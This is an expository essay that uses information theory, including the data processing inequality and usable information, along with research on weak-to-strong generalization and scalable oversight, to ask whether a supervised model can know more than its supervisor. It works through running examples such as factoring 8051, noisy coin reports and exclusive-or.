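# Whether a supervised model can know more than its supervisor: the view from computation-bounded information theory

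## What it would mean for a model to know more than its supervisor

Developers usually build an AI model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. Then a supervisor, which can be a person, a program or another model, judges the model's outputs, and training makes the behaviour the supervisor approves of more likely. The training signal is everything the supervisor passes to the model in training (labels, preferences, critiques, rewards). The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and it learns to give answers they rate highly.

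This works as long as the supervisor can tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked or whether it is safe to run. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that judging takes more work as a model's written reasoning gets longer, and that on tasks at or beyond expert difficulty, evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors at all.

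It is puzzling how a model that learns from a supervisor's judgements could end up knowing more than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues see reasons on both sides. Training pushes the model to match its supervisor, errors included, so a model that learned perfectly should end up as a copy of the supervisor. But a model that can write complicated code presumably already has some grasp of whether the code follows the instructions, and then the supervisor only has to elicit that knowledge. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) considers a harder case, in which the supervisor can neither solve the task nor judge a solution to it.

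### A supervisor who can multiply but cannot factor

Suppose a supervisor can multiply any two whole numbers but cannot factor a number, that is, find smaller whole numbers whose product is that number. This supervisor could not find the factors of 8051, but if given 83 and 97, could confirm them with one multiplication.

The number 8051 comes from *A Tale of Two Sieves* (Pomerance, 1996), a history of factoring methods by a mathematician who invented one of them. Pomerance was given five minutes to factor it in a high-school contest around 1960. The slow method is to try divisors one at a time up to the square root, which is about 90, since the smaller of two factors can't be larger than that. He spent a couple of minutes looking for a cleverer method, began dividing too late, and missed the problem. The cleverer method was to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7². A difference of two squares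 always splits into a difference times a sum, here (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

Pomerance had all the information he needed once he read the question, because the number 8051 completely determines its factors. He lacked only the few steps of calculation that would find them.

People noticed long ago that some answers are much harder to find than to check. In the 1870s the economist William Stanley Jevons remarked that multiplying is easy and undoing a multiplication is hard. According to the lecture slides *Jevons' Number*, he offered 8,616,460,799 as a number whose factors nobody but him was likely ever to know. They are 89,681 and 96,079, which a pocket calculator can confirm. The factors are what computer scientists call a certificate, which is evidence that makes a hard answer easy to check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives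 a standard example from logic. It can be very hard to find out whether any choice of true and false values makes a long formula true, but anyone given such a choice can check it quickly.

Some answers come with no certificate that this supervisor can use. Suppose the model correctly labels 8053 as prime, meaning it has no factors except 1 and itself. No single multiplication can show this, so the supervisor must either try dividing 8053 by all 24 primes up to 89 or trust the answer.

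### Three things "knowing more" can mean

The weakest claim is that the model answers more questions correctly than its supervisor does. This certainly happens. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on transcripts of online chess games between low-rated players. Models trained only on games between players rated no higher than 1000, or no higher than 1300, played at about 1500.

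A model that perfectly imitates a crowd of players gives each move the average of the probabilities that the players give it. Its expected score is then the average of the players' expected scores, which cannot exceed the best player's. Zhang and colleagues got their gain by making the model choose its most probable move nearly every time, which amounts to a majority vote. Weak players blunder in different positions, so the vote cancels many of their blunders. This requires a varied crowd. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the data.

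The two successful chess models arguably knew nothing that was missing from their training data, since a majority can only vote for moves that players made. A second, stronger claim is that the model holds knowledge that was absent from the training signal. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026), a mathematical study of students that learn by copying imperfect teachers, shows why the difference matters. A student can do better than a teacher whose errors are random, but imitation can't recover a factor that the teacher lacks altogether, because that factor never enters the signal. For example, a supervisor who makes occasional slips in multiplication can train a model that slips less, but one who firmly believes that 7 × 8 is 54 will train a model that answers 54, unless the model has some other way of getting 56.

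*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) offers a computable definition of what it means for a language model to hold knowledge. For a given question, it pairs each correct answer in a set of plausible answers with each incorrect one. The model's knowledge is the fraction of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. The scoring can be based on only the probabilities of the model's outputs, or on its internal activity. Across three open-weight models and about 1,700 factual questions, internal scoring found more knowledge than any output-based method tested, with a relative gap that averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for one model to 57% for another. In 9% of the questions, internal scoring ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

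So a model can hold an answer and still get the question wrong. But a supervisor hoping to exploit this would need correct answers to other questions, because the internal score came from a classifier that Gekhman and colleagues trained on some 2,000 other questions whose answers were already known.

The third claim, which matters most in practice, is that the supervisor can get the knowledge out and rely on it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes this task as "extracting trustworthy information from untrustworthy models". The model has to be honest, meaning it reports what it believes. Burns and colleagues distinguish this from truthfulness, which requires the report to be correct. The supervisor also needs good grounds for believing the report. The supervisor can check the factors 83 and 97 by multiplying them,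 but a supervisor who will not do the 24 trial divisions needed to check that 8053 is prime can rely only on the model's track record.

Scalable oversight is a set of methods meant to let a supervisor judge work it could not judge unaided. The supervisor has much less skill, time or computing power than the model, so the methods must produce sound judgments even when the supervisor could not do the work itself.

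The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted a little. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a 2016 definition about making good use of scarce human attention and a 2022 definition, from Bowman and colleagues, about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) keeps the newer emphasis, with a "bounded" overseer that cannot reproduce the computation it assesses. *Comprehension Audits* also reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production.

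Testing a method of this kind eventually requires checking whether the supervisor's confidence was justified. Bowman and colleagues use a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task at which the model is better than ordinary people and worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers with help from the model but not from the experts, who only grade the results at the end. In a simplified trial that used answer keys instead of experts, people who chatted with an unreliable assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial was small, with results from four participants per task on 100 questions. A supervisor also needs to know which answers to trust, which a better overall score does not show.

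### Entropy, mutual information and Markov chains

Arguments about whether a model can exceed its supervisor often turn on how much information passes from one to the other, and information theory supplies the measure. Entropy is the average uncertainty about something, counted in bits. If the possible outcomes x have probabilities p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A flip of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A flip of a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0, because it always lands heads.

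Now suppose a friend looks at the fair coin and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in a hundred. After you hear "heads", the probability of heads is 0.99, and the uncertainty that remains is

−(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits.

You began with 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin and have 0.081 bits left, so the report reduced your uncertainty by 0.919 bits. This reduction is the mutual information between the coin and the report. In general, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once you know Y.

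Shannon (1948) worked out these numbers in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* for binary digits sent down a noisy line. He explained that the answer is not simply 0.99 because the listener does not know which reports are wrong, and this uncertainty reduces the information they carry. If the friend guesses without looking at the coin, half the reports will be right, yet they carry no information. A friend who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, provided you know which friend you have. Accuracy and information are different quantities, and a supervisor's labels can be high in one and low in the other.

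Suppose next that your friend passes the report to a second friend, who never sees the coin. The coin, the report and the second friend's version of it form a Markov chain, written X → Y → Z. Once you know the report, the second friend's version gives you no more information about the coin. In the simplest picture of supervised training, the truth is the coin, the supervisor's labels are the report, and the trained model is the second friend. The data processing inequality says that the last link in such a chain can't contain more information about the first than the middle one does. This limit applies to real training only if the model learns about the truth solely through the supervisor's labels. A model that has also read much of the internet has another source of information about the truth.

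These measures also ignore the effort needed to extract information. The entropy of the factors of 8051, given the number itself, is zero because the number determines them. By these measures, the young Pomerance had complete information about the factors even though he spent five minutes failing to find them. The theory of usable information addresses this by counting only the information that a predictor with limited resources can extract.

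### Where the extra knowledge can come from

If a model knows something that its supervisor does not, the knowledge could have come from four sources: earlier training data, the labels themselves, an outside check, and computation. The following sections cover which of these sources each training method uses, which is often more than one.

Earlier training data is the most obvious source. A model may have seen the difference-of-squares trick in a textbook before this supervisor trained it, and the supervisor's approval then merely prompts the model to use it. Burns and colleagues hope to draw on this source. They also warn that it may make their own results look too good, since pretraining data already contains much human-level work on the tasks they tested. Knowledge that no human has written down might be harder to elicit.

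Labels can contain more information than the people who wrote them realise. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a model trained on the writing of simulated experts about a fictional world. With 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts and wrong in different random ways, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. A model can achieve such a gain by choosing the experts' most common answer. It can also learn to follow whichever expert writes most about a subject, if experts mostly write about what they know. Or it can combine facts that no single expert knew together. For example, if one expert knows whom a woman married and another knows where her husband was born, the model can say where the woman's husband was born. Similarly, a supervisor who writes out a long table of products has also written down many factorings, even if they can't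 find them when asked.

An outside check is a test whose result does not depend on what the supervisor or the model believes. Examples include running a program, playing a game to its end, and submitting a proof to a proof checker. Pomerance writes that in factoring, "the integers have the last and definitive word". Some training schemes have no outside check. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies one in which a model invents questions, answers each several times, and treats its most frequent answer as correct. If the model is consistently wrong about something, nothing in that procedure will reveal the error.

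Computation is the strangest of the four because it brings in no new information. Someone who factors 8051 by trial division consults no book or teacher, yet learns its factors. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, are sceptical that models can improve without limit by training on their own output. They say that processing cannot add to the initial information, but they grant that different ways of searching and representing it can make different parts of it accessible.

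Lechner and colleagues doubt that an AI system's advantage over people will be computational, which they say work on scalable oversight has largely assumed. No physical machine, they argue, is likely to solve the worst cases of the hardest search problems, so a model that seems to solve such problems has probably learned something about which cases tend to occur in the world. The contest problem illustrates this. The difference-of-squares trick is quick only when the two factors are close to the square root, which is true of few numbers. But people who set contest problems like numbers with a neat solution, as Pomerance guessed at the time. A model that had learned this would try the trick first, and to an onlooker it would seem to be very fast at arithmetic.

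## The data processing inequality and what it forbids

For a Markov chain X → Y → Z, such as the coin, the first friend's report and the second friend's version of it, the data processing inequality is

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The first friend's report carries 0.919 bits about the toss. If the second friend also slips one time in a hundred, the final version is wrong whenever exactly one of them slips. That happens 1.98% of the time, so the final version carries 0.860 bits. However long the second friend thinks about the report, the final version can't carry more than 0.919 bits.

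The proof takes a few lines, and Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a compact version. Add up the information that Y and Z together give about X. You can count Y first and then whatever Z adds, or Z first and then whatever Y adds. By the chain rule for mutual information, the total is the same:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

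The term I(X;Z|Y) is what Z adds for someone who already knows Y. In a Markov chain it is zero, so

I(X;Z) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Z).

The last term is the information lost in the last link. It can't be negative, because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so the inequality follows.

The proof puts no limit on how much computation goes into turning Y into Z, but it assumes that the rule for doing so uses no knowledge of X beyond what Y provides. Suppose the second friend follows the rule "repeat the report if it is right, and reverse it if it is wrong". The result is always correct, but only someone who has seen the coin can follow this rule. In a blog post defending the inequality, Nottingham finds this flaw in a published counterexample. Its processing step subtracts from each data point the true mean of the distribution it came from, which the observer is not supposed to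 know.

### A model trained on its own outputs

The same reasoning limits a model that learns from its own outputs. Wang and colleagues write X for the capability the model is trying to acquire and Pₜ for its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at round t. The model generates data Qₜ, and training on that data turns Pₜ into Pₜ₊₁. This gives the chain

X → Pₜ → (Pₜ, Qₜ) → Pₜ₊₁.

By the inequality, I(Pₜ₊₁;X) ≤ I(Pₜ,Qₜ;X). But the model made Qₜ from Pₜ and random sampling, so anyone who knew Pₜ would learn nothing more about X from Qₜ. The right-hand side is therefore just I(Pₜ;X), and

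I(Pₜ₊₁;X) ≤ I(Pₜ;X).

Wang and colleagues call this Generative Containment. It holds for any method of generating data and training on it. Because it applies to every round, the model can never hold more information about X than it started with. The derivation assumes that neither generation nor training uses any signal about X beyond what is already in Pₜ, and that the sampling noise is independent of X. Checking the outputs against an answer key would break the first assumption.

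Li and colleagues derive the same bound for a slightly different loop, in which each new model learns only from data the previous model generated and so receives no information that the data leaves out. In Wang and colleagues' loop, training starts from the old parameters, which can preserve some of that missing information.

Li and colleagues then describe collapse as the predicted outcome of such a loop. The inequality alone implies only that information cannot increase, so it allows for no change. In practice, information declines each round because samples are finite, capacity is limited and training is imperfect.

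In an example from their own work, they trained a judge model to decide whether answers met a user's requirements, which the judge had to infer from the conversation, and then retrained it repeatedly on its own verdicts. The answers stayed the same throughout, but the judge accepted fewer of them each time and ended up rejecting nearly all of them. This fits the theory, because the loop contained nothing that could have corrected the judge, but the theory doesn't explain why the judge became harsher rather than more lenient.

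When an outside signal S enters the loop, the bound gains a term. Writing Zₜ for the model at round t, Li and colleagues get

I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ) + I(X;S|Zₜ).

The new term is whatever the signal reveals about X beyond what the model already holds. Gwern's *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* gives a sense of its size. A person who picks one output from 1,024 adds at most 10 bits (log₂ 1024 = 10). Random sampling adds nothing on its own and only supplies the candidates. Blalock, a machine-learning writer who asked how model-written training data could help at all, also concluded that most of the benefit comes from filtering.

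Li and colleagues stress that the signal must be stable, so that it doesn't drift along with the model. Stability alone isn't enough. A frozen copy of the starting model never drifts, but it contains nothing the starting model lacked, so at best it can restore what later rounds lost.

### Contingent facts and implied facts

If someone tosses a coin and keeps the result secret, a model that has to name the result will be right half the time, even after a thousand rounds of self-training. The result is a contingent fact for this model, meaning that the information the model has doesn't determine it. The inequality fully applies to such facts. The model can do better only if it gets the result or some evidence of it from someone.

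The factors of 8051 are an implied fact, because they follow from something the model already has. Suppose we pick two different primes below 100 at random and multiply them. There are 300 possible pairs, so the choice has an entropy of log₂ 300 ≈ 8.23 bits. The product determines the pair, so it also carries 8.23 bits about it. If a model is given the product and names a pair at random, its answers carry 0 bits about the true pair, but if it works through the divisions, they carry all 8.23. Both results satisfy the data processing inequality, which caps the information in the answers at 8.23 bits. A model could therefore go from the first performance to the second by practising alone, without violating the inequality.

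*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) puts the same point in general form. The truth reaches a model's answer through a series of steps. Only part of the relevant context becomes the model's input, the model turns the input into an internal representation, and the representation produces the answer. Information about the truth can fall at each step and never rises. The ceiling for any model is therefore

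I(input; truth) / H(truth).

For the secret coin toss, this ratio is 0, or 0.919 if the prompt includes the careless friend's report. For factoring, it is 1 whether the number has four digits or four hundred, because the ceiling does not depend on how hard the calculation is.

The closed-loop bound is even less informative when X is a single mathematical fact, such as the factors of 8051. These factors have zero entropy, so I(Pₜ;X) is zero both before and after the model learns them, and the bound becomes 0 ≤ 0.

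Gwern concludes that the inequality "means much less than meets the eye", because what a learner gets out of a dataset also depends on how much computation it uses. One of Gwern's examples is a language model that learns chess from games played by Stockfish, a superhuman chess program. The rules of chess already determine the best moves, so in Shannon's sense the games add no information about good play. But the model gets the results of Stockfish's calculations without having to repeat them.

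*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) presents it as a paradox that deterministic steps cannot add information, yet mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* addresses a similar puzzle, which is why training a model on its own judgements should help when the model cannot create information it lacks.

Implied facts are also a problem for Li and colleagues' criterion, which says that synthetic data improves a model only if an outside signal adds information about the target. They count proof checkers among the clearest successes. But whether a proof is valid follows from the proof and the rules of logic. If the model already has both, the checker's verdict adds zero bits, and by the criterion the model should learn nothing from it. The same is true of running a program the model wrote. Blalock cites a project in which a model wrote its own programming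 puzzles and got much better at solving them when it trained only on solutions that worked. The test results were useful because the model could not reliably predict them, even though they followed from code it already had.

Many practical questions involve both facts that must be measured and facts that can be calculated. Whether a bridge will carry a given load, for example, depends on the laws of mechanics and the strength of its steel. The model can't work out the strength of the steel by reasoning, so someone has to measure it. Once the model has that measurement, it can calculate whether the bridge will hold.

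### Earlier training as a second route to the truth

The simple chain from truth to labels to model does not describe a pretrained model, which has other sources of information about the truth. Write L for the labels and E for what the model retained from earlier training. The final model Z depends on both, and the algebra that Li and colleagues use for outside signals gives

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;L) + I(X;E|L).

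Suppose a supervisor's report of a coin toss is wrong one time in a hundred, and the model has also seen a newspaper report with the same error rate, whose mistakes are independent of the supervisor's. Each report carries 0.919 bits of information about the toss, and together they carry 0.979, so the model can have more information than its supervisor does. It would still be right only 99% of the time, because it has to guess when the reports conflict. But they conflict in only about 2% of cases, and when they agree the model can be almost certain, whereas the supervisor can't tell which cases are doubtful.

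The size of the gain depends on the second term. If the newspaper got its story from the supervisor, its report adds nothing to the label. Training on the web also does little to protect a model from a supervisor's mistake if most of the web contains the same mistake.

The second source can even be an older and weaker model. Gwern notes that OpenAI says it has deleted the original training data of GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Some books may have been in that data and in no later dataset. The contents of such a book are contingent facts, so a newer model may be able to learn about them only from GPT-3's outputs.

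Nottingham mainly argues that people who say computation creates information overlook this second route. One supposed example is decryption, in which a computer with enough time recovers a message by trying every key. Nottingham points out that most keys produce gibberish, and that recognising the real message requires some knowledge of the language, which came from other data. The method for trying the keys also had to come from somewhere.

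This is a good reason to look for hidden sources whenever a model seems to produce knowledge from nothing. It applies less to factoring, because although a model has to learn how to divide, the method is the same for every number and contains no information about the factors of a new one. When the model finds that 8,051 is 83 times 97, it can confirm the answer by multiplying, without any outside data.

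### The argument that self-improvement needs symbolic methods

In January 2026 Hector Zenil posted an argument that language models could not keep improving by training on their own outputs without symbolic methods. Zenil and colleagues have since made important revisions to it.

In each round of training, a successor is trained to give high probability to a mixture of real data, with share α, and text from its predecessor, with share 1 − α. If α is zero and the fit is perfect, the successor is identical to its predecessor. With finite samples, the successor is worse. Suppose a model uses some phrase once in every 10,000 sentences and writes 1,000 sentences for its successor. The phrase will be missing from the sample about 90% of the time. A successor that fits such a sample exactly will never use the phrase, and neither will any model trained on the successor's text. Other errors also accumulate,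 because there is no real data to correct them.

A steady supply of real data changes the result. In the ideal case, the model's distance from the truth is multiplied by 1 − α each round, where α is the fraction of the data that is real. When α is 0.1, less than a tenth of the original error remains after 22 rounds.

In the January version, Zenil argued that collapse follows if the share of real data shrinks towards zero. The revision corrects this, because even a shrinking share can add up to enough real data over many rounds to prevent collapse. For example, if the share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on, the error remaining after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of the original, which goes to zero.

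The proposed remedy is what Zenil and colleagues call symbolic model synthesis. The system builds an explicit program, equation or causal model that could have produced its data, and then tests what follows from it. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, a system that arrives at the program "print the even numbers" also gets 10 and 12, which were missing from the sample. The January version included a proposition that a preference for short programs lets a system escape the data processing inequality. Zenil and colleagues now reject that claim. A preference for short programs is one more thing the system brings to the problem. If M is the unknown mechanism behind the data, D the observations, B the background knowledge and Y the system's output, then

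I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;D,B)

whether the system is symbolic or not.

Their revised position is that methods differ in how much of the available information they can reach with a given budget. In their words, "Formal information conservation sets a ceiling; it does not choose an empirical method." Suppose you want to factor 8051. With a budget of ten trial divisions by successive primes, you get as far as 29 and learn only that 8051 has no prime factor that small. The difference-of-squares method starts from the same number and has the same ceiling, but it finds both factors on its first try.

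This concession removes much of the inequality's apparent support for the conclusion. If every method has the same ceiling, the case for symbolic methods has to rest on evidence about how well different methods search. Zenil and colleagues offer some. They compared 26 language models with an ideal predictor that considers 177,591 simple rules for generating a sequence of digits and gives more weight to shorter rules. If such a predictor also gives a tenth of its initial weight to a standard code that only counts how often each digit appears, it can never fall more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits behind that code. On their worst 24-digit sequences, the language models fell between 4.5 and 128 bits behind it. Training to predict text evidently didn't make them search over programs ideally. But the test had them predict bare digits, and Zenil and colleagues accept that it doesn't show neural networks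 are incapable of such a search.

They also define symbolic methods by what a system does, so a neural network that writes programs and tests them against evidence counts as symbolic. A coding agent that writes a program, runs it and revises it after a failure therefore already does something close to what they recommend. Their conclusion then amounts to the claim that a model needs some way to find out when it is wrong, which is much easier to accept than the claim that language models have reached a dead end.

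Popular accounts left out most of these conditions. Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* quotes a blog post claiming that the January paper proved recursive self-improvement in language models "mathematically impossible". The article replies that the theorem concerns "a system nobody is building", because successful self-training uses unit tests, proof checkers or games with a definite winner.

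That reply is a little too strong. R-Zero, the majority-vote scheme that Wang and colleagues studied, brings in no outside evidence about the right answer, yet its accuracy rises for several rounds before it falls. Shannon's measure of information cannot rise in a closed loop, so it cannot account for what the model gained.

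## Usable information: how computation can make a fact predictable

Mutual information does not depend on the observer's computing power. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that does. A predictor sees either an input x or a blank in its place, then assigns a probability to every possible value of an unknown Y. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the true value y. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2, 2 bits if it was 1/4, and zero if it was 1.

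The predictor must belong to a fixed set V, called the predictive family. V might contain every neural network of a certain size, or every program that finishes within a second. Write f(y|x) for the probability that predictor f gives to y after seeing x. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average payment the family can achieve:

H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f(y|x)].

Here E is the average over the pairs (x, y) that actually occur, and "inf" is the lowest value that predictors in V can reach or come arbitrarily close to. The same formula with a blank card instead of x gives the V-entropy, H_V(Y). The V-information, or usable information, is the amount the input saves:

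I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, these quantities are Shannon's entropy and mutual information. Other choices of V give other familiar measures. For example, with a certain family of linear predictors, V-information is the R² of linear regression times the variance of Y.

Xu and colleagues add a condition called optional ignorance. If a predictor in V can output certain probabilities, V must also contain a predictor that outputs those same probabilities for every input, including a blank card. Someone who has the input can then always use the best blank-card forecast, so V-information is never negative.

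Suppose instead that a predictor shown one coin had to assign a 90% probability to a second, unrelated coin matching it. Its loss would be 0.152 bits half the time and 3.322 bits the other half, an average of 1.74 bits. If it were shown a blank card, it could assign 50% and have a loss of 1 bit, so the first coin would seem to carry −0.74 bits of information about the second. Neural networks usually satisfy the condition, because they can ignore an input by giving it a weight of zero.

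### Exclusive-or, with and without a multiplication

Let a and b be two fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1. Let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. The tosses determine Y, so they carry 1 bit of mutual information about it.

Let V be the logistic predictors, which add up their inputs with adjustable weights and convert the total z into a probability:

P(Y = 1) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁a + w₂b.

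With a blank card, the best forecast is 50%, so H_V(Y) = 1 bit. The table shows z in the four equally likely cases, first for a predictor that sees only a and b, then for one that also sees their product ab.

| a | b | Y | z from a and b | ab | z from a, b and ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | w₀ | 0 | −k |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₀ + w₂ | 0 | k |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₀ + w₁ | 0 | k |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₀ + w₁ + w₂ | 1 | −k |

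A good predictor needs z to be negative in the first and last rows and positive in the middle two. With only a and b this is impossible, because the first and last values of z have the same sum as the middle two.

The predictor gains nothing from a and b. Its loss is g(z) = log₂(1 + e^z) when Y is 0, and g(−z) when Y is 1. With the sign of z reversed in the two middle rows, where Y is 1, the four numbers that go into g add up to zero. The graph of g curves upwards, so the average of g over these numbers is at least g of their average, which is g(0) = 1 bit. Setting every weight to zero gives a loss of exactly 1 bit, so H_V(Y|a,b) = 1 and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

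Now give the predictor ab as well, and let

z = k(2a + 2b − 4ab − 1).

This produces the last column of the table, which has the right sign in every row. The log loss is log₂(1 + e^(−k)), which is 0.0097 bits when k is 5 and approaches zero as k grows. So H_V(Y|a,b,ab) = 0, and the usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. (To keep the family the same in both cases, we can give every predictor three inputs and set the third to 0 in the first case.) Multiplying a and b adds no mutual information, because a and b already determine their product, but it makes one bit usable.

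V-information describes the best predictor in a family, which may not be the one in use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) notes that two systems can each have 1 bit of usable information but have error rates of zero and one half. A logistic predictor given a, b and ab is still wrong half the time if its weights are left at zero.

### Decryption and one-way functions

Xu and colleagues use RSA encryption as their example. Anyone can encrypt a message using two published numbers, but decrypting it requires the secret factors of one of them. Suppose the published numbers are 8051 and 5. To send the message 42, you raise it to the fifth power, divide by 8051 and keep the remainder, 7400. The recipient raises 7400 to the power 3149, divides by 8051 and keeps the remainder, which is 42. The exponent 3149 is easy to find if you know that 8051 is 83 × 97, because it is chosen so that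 5 × 3149 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 82 × 96. For a published number 600 digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find the exponent without being told the factors.

Let X be an intercepted message, t(X) its decrypted form, and Y whether it orders an attack. An observer with unlimited computation could turn either form into the other, so both have the same mutual information with Y. But if V is a family of predictors that can read ordinary language, then

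I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0.

Decryption has raised the usable information and left the mutual information unchanged.

A one-way function has a fast method for computing its output, but no fast method has more than a negligible chance of recovering an input that produces a given output. Multiplying two large primes, which RSA relies on, appears to be such a function, though nobody has proved that any exist. Mutual information is symmetric, so the product carries as much information about the primes as the primes carry about the product. V-information need not be symmetric. If V contains only fast predictors, the primes make the product fully predictable, while the product is of little help in predicting the primes. The primes must be large for this asymmetry to hold, since a predictor could look up the factors of all 300 products of two different primes below 100 in a small table.

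*From Entropy to Epiplexity* proves a related result, assuming that one-way functions of a certain kind exist. For fast predictors, the total uncertainty about an input and its output depends on which they predict first, whereas Shannon's total is the same in either order. Pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a long one that looks random to any fast observer, rely on the same kind of one-way calculation.

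Xu and colleagues also tested V-information on 20-frame videos of two moving digits. In one version the digits moved by a fixed rule, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information, and it could not be used to work out their order. With an image-predicting neural network as V, nearby frames generally carried more usable information about each other than distant ones. This difference was enough to recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

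### Estimating usable information from samples

In practice, researchers have only a finite set of examples. Mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate from samples of text or images, which have a great many dimensions. For V-information, a researcher finds the predictor in V that does best on the examples with the input and the one that does best without it, then subtracts one average payment from the other. Xu and colleagues prove that with N examples, the estimate has a probability of at least 1 − 2δ of falling within

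4R_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

of the true value. B limits the size of any single payment, and R_N measures how well the family can fit pure noise in N examples. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N. Suppose that no predictor ever gives an outcome a probability below 0.7%, which makes B about 5 in natural logarithms. At 95% confidence, the second term is then 0.39 bits for 10,000 examples and 0.039 bits for a million. R_N is larger for a more flexible family, which therefore needs more examples.

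The guarantee assumes that the researcher has found the best predictor in V for those examples. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) note in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that nobody can be sure of this for large language models. Researchers train a model and assume that it is close to the best predictor.

In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) used such estimates to look for shortcuts in datasets. One dataset labels pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For the language model T5-base, the pairs carried 0.969 bits of usable information about the label. The words the two sentences had in common carried 0.289 bits by themselves, almost 30% of the total. They also studied datasets that record which of two answers a judge preferred, a common kind of training signal, and found that the difference in length often helped to predict the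 preference.

### The supervisor's family inside the model's

Let S be the family of predictors available to a supervisor and M the family available to a model. Suppose that every predictor in S is also in M. The model can then match any forecast the supervisor can make, so

H_M(Y|X) ≤ H_S(Y|X).

The same is true with a blank card. A larger family can therefore lower V-entropy but never raise it. V-entropy cannot fall below Shannon's entropy, and *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) defines the V-entropy gap as the difference between the two. For exclusive-or, the gap is 1 bit for a logistic supervisor and zero for a model that can also multiply.

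A larger family of predictors can have less V-information, because V-information is the difference between two entropies and a larger family can lower both. Suppose that 90% of a factory's parts pass inspection, and that X is a report stating whether a given part passed. The supervisor can only assign a pass a probability of 1, 0 or 1/2. Without the report, it has to choose 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit, because a wrong answer given with certainty has infinite loss. The model can also choose 90%, which lowers the average loss to 0.469 bits. With the report, both have zero loss. The report's usable information is therefore 1 bit for the supervisor and only 0.469 bits for the model, although the model's forecasts are never worse. If the two families predict equally well without the input, the larger one always has at least as much V-information.

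Almudévar and Ortega (2026) tested a case of this kind in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. They measured how well one layer of an image-recognition network could be used to reconstruct another, using three families of transformations, each contained in the next. The baseline without any input was the same for all three. For every pair of layers they compared, the measured similarity was higher with a larger family. Some layers that looked quite different under the smallest family looked almost identical under the largest.

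A model could know more than its supervisor on questions where H_M(Y|X) is low and H_S(Y|X) is high. Both have the same input, but only the model can predict the answer from it. The model may be able to help by giving the supervisor a processed input, such as ab alongside a and b, or a debate transcript. The calculation above assumed that the third number really was ab, but a supervisor who gets it from a model needs to check. A supervisor who can only add and compare can do this, because a bit c equals ab exactly when it is no larger than a, no larger than b, and at least a + b − 1.

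Real observers may not nest this neatly, and Frey and Ethayarajh treat people and machines as two separate families. For each of more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, they estimated how much the text helped one language model predict whether another, acting as a shopping agent, would select the product. After the release of ChatGPT, this figure rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no change in how informative the listings were to people. The data can't establish why the listings changed.

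### Who pays for the processing

Nottingham objects that in examples like these "we get the processing functions for free", even though somebody had to learn how to do the processing, usually from far more data than they later apply it to. The post is tentative, and Nottingham mentions having no training in the field.

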